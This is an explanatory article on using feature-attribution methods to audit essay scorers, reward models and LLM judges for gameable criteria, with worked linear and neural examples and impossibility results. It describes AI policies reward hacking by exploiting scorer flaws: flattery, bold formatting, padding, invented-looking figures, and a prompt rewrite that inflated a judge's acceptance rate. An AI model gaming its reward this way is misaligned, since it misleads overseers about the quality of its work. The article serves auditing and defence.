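# Feature attribution for finding gameable criteria in automated scorers and reward models

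## Automated scorers and the criteria that can be gamed

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output, such as a score, by giving each feature of the input a number for its contribution. When auditors apply these methods to an automated scorer, a program that rates or compares pieces of work, the results indicate which properties of the work affect its scores. Some of those properties may have little to do with quality. If an essay scorer gives extra marks for long words, a student can raise their score by using longer words without improving the essay. Similarly, if a scorer of chatbot answers gives extra marks for bold type, a chatbot trained on its scores can learn to overuse bold type. Auditors look for such criteria so that developers can remove them before someone exploits them.

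### Essay scorers, reward models and LLM judges

Essay scoring is among the earliest uses of language technology in education. A well-known program is e-rater, from the testing organisation ETS. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, the program measures features of essays that human raters have already marked, finds weights that relate those features to the marks, and applies the same formula to new essays. The listed features include the proportion of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, the complexity of the vocabulary, scores for organisation and development, and credit for idiomatic phrasing. ETS concedes that the engine cannot read, and uses it together with human ratings in the GRE and TOEFL writing sections.

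Newer essay scorers replace some of the hand-made measurements with a large language model (LLM). *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes one for a situational judgement test, which asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between the two leaders of a group project. The LLM checks the response for relevant behaviours, and a regression turns the results into a mark between 1 and 5.

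A reward model scores the answers of a language model. Its training data are comparisons: for a prompt $x$, a person or another AI system has looked at two responses and chosen one. Engineers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer, the reward head, which turns the model's final internal state into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for the prompt and a response $y$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training objective from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. That model gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of the score, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and training minimises the loss

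$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\theta$ the parameters of the model. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. When both responses have the same score, the model gives the chosen one a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response is two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13; when it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore moves the scores of each pair apart, in the direction of the label.

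The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 3.2 means little unless it is compared with another response's reward. The loss also doesn't include labellers' reasons for their choices. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length, even if no labeller cared about length.

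An LLM judge needs no training on comparisons. A developer prompts a language model to grade an answer or pick the better of two, often with a rubric, a list of criteria to apply. The verdict also depends on how the model interprets and applies the rubric, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The kinds of scorer overlap. Walsh and Ivan's essay scorer has an LLM judge inside it, and an LLM judge can supply the comparisons for training a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

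### Who raises the score, and how

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the theory of people who want a better score from an algorithm, such as test takers whose essays are scored automatically. In the standard model, a test taker chooses the change to her features that maximizes the gain in score minus the cost of the change. The model usually assumes that she knows the scoring rule exactly. Podimata calls this assumption far from reality, and students do work from coaching, advice and guesses.

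A policy is the language model that developers train to raise a reward. The training algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As Wahi observes, favouring high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate the policy on the scorer's mistakes. The policy doesn't need to want a high score, and no part of this process needs to represent the scorer's weakness. Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, can have a similar effect without training. A change is therefore easy for a policy to make if it is close to what the model already does and training can easily find it.

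A developer seeking a place on a leaderboard run by an LLM judge can act in more ways, by retraining the model, selecting among its answers, or rewriting its instructions. Rewriting the instructions alone can greatly change a judge's verdicts. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

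Researchers call such gains reward hacking, meaning that the score rises in ways that do not serve its purpose, but they define the term differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an earlier formal definition, also used by Wang and colleagues, in which the true objective must get worse as the score rises. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires only that a policy improve the measured objective through omissions or artifacts rather than a better outcome, and Wahi explicitly includes exploits that leave quality unchanged. The revised prompt counts as reward hacking under the broad definition but not the strict one. The broad definition is more useful for auditing scoring criteria, since padding that makes an essay no better or worse still earns an undeserved mark.

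The term also covers behaviour that has little to do with the text being scored, such as tampering with a program's test environment. Feature attribution is most useful for what Wang and colleagues call feature-level exploitation, in which a policy amplifies surface traits such as verbosity, inflated politeness, agreement with the user, or formatting. They argue that optimisation tends towards these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

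A scorer's error does harm only if it varies with something the scored party can change. Wahi gives the limiting case of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so selecting the highest scores still selects the best work.

### Three conditions for a gameable criterion

A property of the work is a gameable criterion when it meets three conditions:

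1. **Dependence.** The score depends on the property: if the property changes and everything else stays the same, the score rises.
2. **Cost.** The scored party can change the property cheaply.
3. **Quality.** Changing the property does not improve the work.

A spurious criterion is a property that raises the score but is not part of the quality the scorer should measure. It is gameable if it is easy to produce.

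The conditions build on the causal distinction between gaming and improvement in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019). The paper treats a person's response to a scoring rule as an intervention. The person has gamed the rule if the response changes the prediction but not the true quality, and has improved if it changes both. The paper's example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. The company's classifier can be the same whether contributing makes people better engineers or skilled engineers simply contribute more. In the first case, an applicant who contributes more in order to pass the screen becomes a better engineer. In the second, her extra contributions are not evidence of her skill.

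Feature attribution shows only how much a score depends on each feature. It does not show how hard a feature is to change or how changing it affects the quality of the work, so both have to be judged from knowledge of the task. Spelling and sentence structure are part of what a writing exam measures, but they are irrelevant in Walsh and Ivan's situational judgement test, which measures skills such as collaboration. The same attribution to sentence structure could therefore be appropriate in a scorer for the writing exam and a fault in a scorer for the judgement test.

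Whether people game a criterion depends partly on how hard it is to change the measured property without improving true quality. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier relies only on a property that has no effect on true quality, yet people respond by improving because changing the property together with its underlying cause is easier than changing the property alone. An auditor who checked only whether the classifier relies on the property and whether the property affects quality would call this criterion a fault, even though it leads people to do better work.

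A flattering opening is the simplest of four candidates that show how the definition works. A policy can praise the user's question in a dozen words that add nothing to the answer, so the only doubt is whether the score depends on the praise, which attribution can investigate. The result may differ between scorers. None of the features that ETS lists for e-rater measures flattery, but a reward model could have learned to credit it from labellers who liked reading it.

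Factual correctness is not a gameable criterion, even when it contributes more to the score than anything else. Correct facts improve an informative answer, and a policy that lacks the knowledge cannot easily supply them. It can easily produce details that only look factual, such as exact dates, percentages and invented references. An attribution to "contains specific figures" does not show whether the scorer checked those figures. Some scorers hardly measure truth at all. ETS regards e-rater as suited to tasks that assess the quality of writing rather than the correctness of the claims. Under such a scorer, a false claim may not lower the score, and a ranking of the features that raise the score will not reveal this gap because truth is not on the list.

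A policy can add bold text with almost no effort, while a student whose exam accepts only plain text cannot use it. Bold text improves a long set of instructions by helping the reader find the steps, but it does nothing for the quality of a two-line reply.

Length causes the most trouble because essays can be lengthened in different ways. A student can add an argument, which takes effort and may improve the essay, or repeat a paragraph, which takes no effort and doesn't improve it. Walsh and Ivan recount that repetition has raised the marks given by early essay scorers and some later neural ones. A single attribution to word count doesn't distinguish these changes, so the auditor has to separate them before judging whether length meets the conditions on effort and quality.

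### Kinds of feature, and local and global attribution

Every attribution begins with a choice of features. If the features are words and a response opens with "What a wonderful question", the method assigns a number to each of those words. This shows where in the text the score comes from, but the auditor still has to guess whether flattery, enthusiasm or the specific word "wonderful" affected it.

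If the features are named attributes of the whole response, such as flattery, the auditor labels each response as flattering or not and estimates how much the label contributes to the score. Many attributes, including length, sentiment and complexity, can't be located in a specific part of the text. The results are easy to read, but someone has to think of the attribute first.

The features can also be directions in the scorer's internal state, which are patterns of activity that may respond to compliments in any wording. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to a model's parts as the same kind of problem as attribution to its inputs, with credit for the output assigned to parts instead of inputs. An internal direction can correspond to a criterion that nobody had thought of, but it has no label, so the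 auditor has to work out what it represents.

An attribution is local when it explains one score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a list of numbers that divides credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. The numbers are always relative to a baseline, a reference input that the method compares with the scored input. Many methods are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score. Sarpong and Commey stress that every method makes such assumptions and that a different baseline can give a different answer for the same text.

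An attribution is global when it describes the scorer's behaviour over many inputs, usually as a ranking of features. An auditor looking for gameable criteria mostly wants a global attribution, since a quirk in a single score is of little use. The usual method is to average the absolute values of local attributions over a sample of inputs. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) notes that such a ranking does not summarise direction. A feature that adds one point to half of the responses and takes one point from the rest gets the same rank as a feature that always adds one point, although only the second is a dependable way to raise the score.

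Averaging is even harder for words, because most words are absent from most texts, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) treats how to combine their scores as an open problem. For example, if a phrase occurs in one response out of a hundred and adds two points there, its average contribution is 0.02 over all responses and 2 over the responses that contain it. With the first average, the phrase ranks too low to be noticed. The second matters more for gaming, since a policy can learn to use the phrase in every response.

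### What the scorer depends on, and what predicts quality

An auditor can ask which properties a scorer depends on, or which properties go together with good work. Attribution methods exist for both questions, and some share a name. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses two versions of Shapley values, a widely used kind of attribution. The first breaks the statistical links between features and credits only the features the model uses. The second keeps the links, so a feature can share the credit of features it correlates with. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data without giving it body mass index. The first version gave the index no importance, but the second gave it some because the index carries information about features the model did use.

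They conclude that the right version depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know which genes drive the response to a drug benefits from seeing credit given to correlated features, since any of them may be worth testing. A loan applicant needs to know which features the bank's model uses. In the paper's simulation, applicants lowered their predicted risk of default far more by changing the features that the link-breaking version ranked highest. Anyone trying to game a scorer also needs to know which features it uses, and so does an auditor trying to find the gameable criteria first.

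Simple comparisons of scores can mislead in a similar way. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who compares the average reward of responses with and without some attribute, such as positive sentiment. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference mixes the effects of sentiment and typos, and it can be large even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

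The quality condition is also about cause, so a feature can predict quality well and still fail it. Suppose that skilled writers tend to write longer essays. Length then predicts quality, and a scorer fitted to human marks becomes more accurate by using it. The scorer stays accurate as long as students write as they did before. But a student who learns that it rewards length can pad her essay without becoming a better writer.

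## Attribution in linear scorers

A linear scorer multiplies each feature of the work by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With features $x_1,\dots,x_k$, weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and a constant $w_0$, the score is

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i x_i.$$

Essay scorers that attach fitted weights to measured features, such as e-rater, are roughly linear. So is the reward head of a reward model, although its inputs are unnamed internal states. Anyone who can read a linear scorer's weights can tell what it rewards without an attribution method. But because the weights give the right answer in advance, linear scorers are useful for showing what the main methods calculate and which assumptions they need.

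The simplest attribution multiplies each weight by the distance between the feature's value and its baseline value $b_i$:

$$c_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i).$$

The constant $w_0$ cancels, so the contributions add up to $f(x)-f(b)$ and the attribution is complete. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at the product of each coefficient and feature value. This product is the feature's contribution when the baseline is zero.

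### An essay scored by hand

Suppose an essay scorer uses a rating of argument quality, the word count and the number of headings, with the formula

$$f = 0.2 + 0.5\,(\text{argument}) + 0.004\,(\text{words}) + 0.1\,(\text{headings}).$$

The baseline is the average essay, and the essay under audit is longer and better argued.

| Feature | Weight | This essay | Average essay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
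| Argument quality | 0.5 per point | 4 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Word count | 0.004 per word | 450 | 300 | +0.6 |
| Headings | 0.1 per heading | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Score | | 4.3 | 3.0 | +1.3 |

Length accounts for more of this essay's lead than its argument does. Dividing a feature's contribution by its deviation gives its weight, so 0.6 points for 150 extra words is 0.004 points a word. Another 100 words would therefore raise the contribution of word count from 0.6 to 1.0 and the score to 4.7, while the other two contributions stay the same. This prediction is exact for any essay and any number of words, because the weights in a linear scorer don't depend on the feature values. The student could gain the same 0.4 points by adding four headings or by improving her argument by 0.8 of a point.

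This assumes that the extra words change nothing else. If 100 words of repetition lower the argument rating by 0.3, the score loses 0.15 points from that rating and the net gain is 0.25. If the student instead uses the 100 words for a new argument that raises the rating by one point, the score rises by 0.9. In both cases, the change in the score is the sum of each feature's weight times the change in that feature. For a linear scorer, attribution is therefore enough to determine whether the score depends on a property.

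### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among the players who produced it together. In an attribution the players are the features. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the score of a mixed input, in which the features in $S$ have the essay's values and the rest have the baseline's, minus the baseline's score. If $N$ is the set of all $k$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

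$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from switching feature $i$ to the essay's value when the features in $S$ have already switched. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average gain from switching feature $i$ over all possible orders.

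Each of the $k$ features is either in the set or out of it, so there are $2^k$ sets, and an exact calculation for an arbitrary scorer needs a score for each. Three features require 8 versions of the essay and twenty require 1,048,576. If 300 words are treated as separate features, the number of versions has 91 digits. Software therefore usually estimates the average from a sample of orders, as Merrick and Taly (2019) describe in *The Explanation Game*, or uses the scorer's known structure.

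In a linear scorer, the bracketed term is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$ for every $S$. The fractions add up to one because they cover every order exactly once, so the average is also $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. In the example, word count adds 0.6 whether it switches first, second or last.

An auditor can also compare the essay with a population of essays and average the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. For linear models with independent features, it gives each feature's contribution as $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, where $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ is the feature's average. It uses the model's constant as the starting value, which is right only when every feature averages zero. In the example, the constant is 0.2 and the contributions total 1.3, so they add up to 1.5 instead of the essay's score of 4.3. The starting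 value has to be 3.0, the score when every feature is at its average. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of methods for insurers, correctly states that the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients for deep networks, where computing $2^k$ scores is out of the question. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has travelled:

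$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions are complete because the rates of change along a path add up to the total change between its ends. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations in practice. A linear scorer needs only one, because the gradient's $i$-th component is $w_i$ everywhere. Its average along the path is therefore also $w_i$, and the attribution is again $w_i(x_i-b_i)$.

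The two methods must agree because they share three properties. Both are complete, both give zero to any feature the scorer ignores, and both are linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of scorers is the sum of their attributions. A linear scorer is the sum of a constant and $k$ one-feature scorers, $w_i x_i$. Each one-feature scorer ignores every feature but its own, so by completeness that feature must receive the entire difference $w_i x_i - w_i b_i$. Any other method with these three properties must therefore give the same attributions.

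For linear scorers, it therefore doesn't matter which method has the better claim to being uniquely correct. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few reasonable conditions single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared, and they offer repaired versions. The choice of method starts to matter when the scorer isn't linear. Suppose a score is the smaller of two features, which have values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole point to the feature with value 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

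### LIME

Integrated gradients requires access to the scorer's gradients. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", requires only scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it as a procedure for one input at a time:

1. Make many altered versions of the input by removing some of its features at random.
2. Obtain the score of each version.
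3. Give more weight to the versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which features are still present, usually with a limit on how many features it may use.

In a linear scorer, the fitted coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word has nothing to do with either subject, and high accuracy had hidden the classifier's reliance on it.

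With a linear scorer, LIME's fit can be perfect. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a version keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it has the baseline value instead. The score of that version is

$$f(b) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x_i-b_i)\,z_i,$$

which is exactly linear in the $z_i$. With enough different versions, and no penalty or limit on the coefficients, the best fit has no error and its coefficients are $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. The closeness weights make no difference, since there is no error for them to distribute.

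LIME's default software departs from this ideal. For tables of numbers, it divides each feature into four ranges and records only whether a version falls in the same range as the input. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficient for a linear scorer then approaches the weight times the difference between the mean of the input's range and the average mean of the other ranges. Suppose the word-count ranges have means of 160, 240, 320 and 480, and the 450-word essay falls in the highest. LIME assigns 0.004 × (480 − 240) = 0.96 points to its length instead of 0.6. A 550-word essay in the same range also gets 0.96, although the scorer gives it 0.4 points more. Features that the scorer ignores still get zero, apart from sampling noise, but the contributions no longer add up to the difference in scores. If the mean of the input's range equals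 the average of the others, the coefficient goes to zero, however large the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg had already warned in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

For text, LIME deletes words. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) studied a scorer that is linear in TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. They found that LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight and its TF-IDF value. The factor comes from a rescaling step that gives every document the same magnitude, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for every word as long as no single word dominates the document. An auditor can therefore trust the ranking of the words but not the number of points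 each one is worth.

Lundberg and Lee found the closeness weights that turn LIME into an estimator of Shapley values. A version that keeps $m$ of the $k$ features must have the weight

$$\pi(m) = \frac{k-1}{\binom{k}{m}\,m\,(k-m)}.$$

The weight is infinite for $m=0$ and $m=k$, which forces the fitted model to match the scorer at the baseline and at the input, so the coefficients must be complete. This version is called Kernel SHAP. LIME and SHAP can also distribute a reward model's single score over the tokens of a response. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* to give a policy more detailed feedback.

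### Units and baselines

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. The example scorer gives 0.004 points per word and 0.1 points per heading, so a ranking by weight puts headings far above length. If the developers had measured length in hundreds of words, its weight would be 0.4 and it would rank above headings, though the scorer would be the same. Contributions don't depend on the unit, because this change divides the deviation by 100 and multiplies the weight by 100.

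A common way to make weights comparable is to standardise them, multiplying each one by the feature's standard deviation in a sample of essays. If word counts have a standard deviation of 120, the standardised weight of length is 0.48 points. This measures how much length contributes to score differences within the sample. Suppose nobody yet knows that length counts, and all the students write close to 300 words, with a standard deviation of 10. The standardised weight falls to 0.04, yet the first student to add 100 words still gains 0.4 points. The same problem arises when the sample comes from a policy that seldom used headings before training. For a gaming audit, a better measure is the weight times the largest change that the scored party can make with little effort. In the example, a student can gain a full point by inserting ten headings, which takes a minute or two, although headings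 made the smallest contribution in the table.

The choice of baseline has similar effects. Merrick and Taly suggest that someone who asks why grading software gave a submission a B+ should compare it with submissions that received an A− rather than with the whole pool. Suppose the typical essay one grade higher has 500 words, 3 headings and an argument rating of 5, for a score of 5.0. Against this baseline, the 4.3-point essay has contributions of −0.5 for argument, −0.2 for length and zero for headings. Length has changed from the largest advantage to a disadvantage, and headings seem irrelevant. The three weights have not changed, so padding still raises the score by the same amount.

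Averaging over many baselines can hide a feature's effect. An essay of average length gains 0.4 points from its length when compared with an essay 100 words shorter and loses 0.4 when compared with one 100 words longer, so the average contribution of length is zero. Merrick and Taly found this problem in a tree-based model of bicycle rentals. For one prediction, the hour of the day had an average contribution close to zero but the largest contribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. They recommend looking at the spread of the contributions before relying on the mean. With a linear scorer, an auditor can avoid the problem by reading the feature's weight.

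### Correlated features

Developers usually obtain the weights by fitting the scorer to human marks, and the fitted weights can be unstable when features are correlated. Suppose that the students nearly always average about 20 words a sentence. A scorer that gives 0.004 points a word and nothing for sentences then produces almost the same scores as one that gives 0.08 points a sentence and nothing for words, or one that gives half of each rate. All three fit the human marks about equally well, so a slightly different sample of essays can produce very different weights. In a regression with two features whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each fitted weight is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about ten times as large and the standard error about three times.

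The scorers agree on ordinary essays but reward different tricks. A student who adds 100 adverbs to her existing sentences gains 0.4 points from the scorer that counts words and nothing from the one that counts sentences. If she splits five long sentences in two instead, the gains are reversed. The combined contribution of both features is stable, so an auditor can report it with some confidence, but she can't use it to determine which trick works.

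The attribution is still correct for the scorer in use, because the scorer's weights determine what it rewards, even if a different sample would have produced different weights. The only precaution needed is to repeat the audit whenever the developers refit the scorer. But if an auditor can't see the weights and has to estimate them from observed scores, the uncertainty in her estimates also affects her conclusions.

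### Credit for a feature the scorer never uses

The two versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared can also differ when features are correlated. The interventional version fills in missing features in a way that ignores their correlation with the features present, while the conditional version uses values that are typical given those features. For a linear scorer, the interventional version gives $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$ even when features are correlated, because the expected score depends only on the features' averages. The conditional version is guaranteed to give the same result only when the features are independent.

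Merrick and Taly show the difference with a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model is a linear scorer with a weight of 1 on being male and 0 on being a good lifter, its only two features, so every man scores 1 and every woman scores 0. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average score is 0.9, so the attributions for a man who lifts well must explain a difference of 0.1.

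Merrick and Taly find that the interventional version gives all 0.1 to being male. In the conditional version, learning that the applicant is male raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Learning that he lifts well does the same, because every good lifter in the population is a man. Whichever feature comes second adds nothing, so each gets 0.05 when averaged over the two orders. An applicant who believed the conditional attribution would train her lifting and see no change in her score, and an auditor who believed it would underestimate how much the company's model depends on sex.

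An auditor can't tell from a method's name which version they have. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent. In this example, Kernel SHAP assigns 0.1 to being male and zero to lifting.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also have a large weight without being related to quality. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned neuroscientists about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor that records only background noise can receive a large weight because subtracting its signal removes that noise from another sensor's signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

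An essay scorer could acquire one from a typing test. Suppose that the length of an essay depends on the quality of the writer's thinking, $q$, and on her typing speed, $t$, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer has two features:

$$x_1 = q + t \ \text{(essay length)}, \qquad x_2 = t \ \text{(typing test)}.$$

The best linear predictor of quality is $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is length and $x_2$ is the typing test score, and it equals $q$ exactly. Length has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The typing test is uncorrelated with quality, but its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the weight on length. Someone who read that weight as evidence about writing would wrongly conclude that fast typists are worse writers. The scorer uses typing speed only to remove its effect on length.

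The weight nevertheless correctly describes how the typing result affects the score. Take a student with $q=0.5$ and $t=1$. Her length is 1.5, her typing result is 1, and her score is 0.5, with contributions of +1.5 and −1.0 relative to the average student. If she deliberately types at average speed in the test, her typing result falls to 0 and her score rises to 1.5, although her essay hasn't changed. The typing test is therefore a gameable criterion, even though the scorer predicted quality without error until someone exploited it.

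A gaming audit should therefore use the scorer's weights, not the features' correlations with quality. An auditor who discarded every feature unrelated to human marks would discard the typing test. The conditional Shapley value also understates the test's effect. For this student, the expected score is 0.75 given only her length, 0 given only her typing result, and 0.5 given both. The typing test therefore contributes 0 when added first and −0.25 when added second, which average to a conditional Shapley value of −0.125. The interventional value is −1.0, which matches the 1.0 she recovers by typing slowly.

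## Attribution in neural scorers

A neural scorer has no fixed weight for each feature. How many points another 100 words add can depend on how long the response already is and on everything else in it. With a linear scorer, the rate of change is constant, so the attribution methods agree and an auditor can use an attribution to predict how the score will change. With a neural scorer, the methods may disagree and the prediction may be wrong.

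Suppose that an essay's score depends only on its length. It rises by 4 points over the first 300 words and then falls by 1 point for every further 100:

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 4n/300 & \text{if } n \le 300,\\ 4-(n-300)/100 & \text{if } n > 300.\end{cases}$$

A 400-word essay scores 3 and an empty one scores 0. With the empty essay as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes +3 to length. Every other complete method does the same, because length is the only feature and its attribution must equal the whole difference in score. If the scorer were linear, the auditor could divide 3 points by 400 words and predict that 100 more words would add 0.75 points. With this scorer, they would lower the score by a full point. The +3 combines a gain of 4 points over the first 300 words with a loss of 1 point over the last 100, and only the loss over the last 100 helps the student decide what to do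 next.

A different baseline changes the answer:

| Baseline essay | Baseline score | Credit for length at 400 words | Effect of 100 more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 225 words | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 300 words | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 500 words | 2 | +1 | −1 |

With the 225-word essay as the baseline, length appears to have no effect on the score. The 300-word and 500-word baselines lie on the same straight part of the curve as the essay being scored, so dividing the credit assigned to length by the difference in length gives the correct rate of −0.01 points per word. But an auditor would need to know the shape of the curve to choose one of those two baselines, and would then have no need for the attribution.

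### Features that interact

Now let the scorer also reward headings. Each heading is worth 0.5 points in an essay of 300 words or more, and proportionally less in a shorter one. The 400-word essay has four headings, so it scores 3 + 2 = 5. Against an empty baseline, four common calculations give four different answers:

| Method | Length | Headings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +4 | +1 | 5 |
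| Integrated gradients | +3.75 | +1.25 | 5 |
| Removing one feature at a time | +5 | +2 | 7 |
| Gradient times distance from baseline | −4 | +2 | −2 |

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If length comes first, it adds 3 points and the headings then add 2. If the headings come first, they add nothing to an essay without words, and length then adds 5. Integrated gradients increases both features together, so the headings receive less than full credit for much of the path. Removing one feature at a time counts the 2 heading points twice, because removing either feature eliminates them.

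All of these calculations are correct. The 2 points exist only when the essay has both words and headings, and the scorer doesn't determine how to divide them between the two. Even so, it is clear that the student would gain 0.5 points by adding a heading and lose 1 point by adding 100 words. Only the gradient has the right sign for both changes, and it fails for larger ones. Its slope of −0.01 points a word implies that cutting the essay to 200 words would raise the score by 2, but the score would fall from 5 to 4.

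Attributions also vary with the population used as a reference. In a second version of their moving-company example, Merrick and Taly consider a model that recommends only men who lift well. The model treats its two features alike, but three of the four kinds of exact Shapley value they computed gave a man who lifts well far more credit for lifting (0.45 to 0.475) than for being male (0.028 to 0.075). Being male got little credit because 90% of the applicants were men. Only the version that weighted every combination of features equally gave both features the same credit, 0.375. Similarly, if a policy already opens most of its responses with a compliment, the compliment could get little credit even if a response would lose many points without it.

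### The impossibility theorems

These examples might be unlucky choices of scorer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They ask what happens to a model's output when one feature of a given input changes by up to some amount $\delta$ while the others stay fixed. An auditor needs the answer to establish that a score depends on a property. The theorem makes four assumptions:

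1. **Completeness.** The method is complete, with the baseline's average score as the reference.
2. **Linearity of the method.** The method is linear, at least for sums of one-feature functions. The scorer itself need not be.
3. **A rich class of models.** The scorer could be any function that behaves in a given way within $\delta$ of the input and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.
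4. **A distant baseline.** At least part of the baseline lies more than $\delta$ from the input, as an all-zero input or a whole training set normally does.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the first two.

The theorem treats the auditor's inference as a hypothesis test. Her null hypothesis could be that the score falls as the essay gets longer, and the alternative that it rises. She sees only the attribution $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$, where $h$ can be any rule she likes. The test's specificity is the probability that she keeps a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects a false one. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1.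 For every complete and linear method and every rule $h$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

No rule based on the attribution is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The length scorer shows how the proof works. With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(x)$ minus the average score of the baseline, which does not depend on the slope at $x$. A second scorer that gives 0.0075 points a word at every length also scores the empty essay at 0 and the 400-word essay at 3. Its attribution is therefore also +3, but its score rises with length. If the auditor's rule rejects with probability $h$ when the attribution is +3, she is right about the falling scorer with probability $1-h$ and about the rising one with probability $h$. These probabilities sum to 1, and her worst-case probabilities for the two kinds of scorer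 can't be higher, so their sum is at most 1.

The construction works for any pair of behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the function fixed near the input and change it further away until the average over the baseline gives the attribution they want. If the length scorer gave very short essays 5 points instead of almost none, the credit for length would change from +3 to −2, even though scores near 400 words stayed the same. For inputs with many features, they use a sum of one-feature functions, so the linearity assumption reduces the problem to a single feature.

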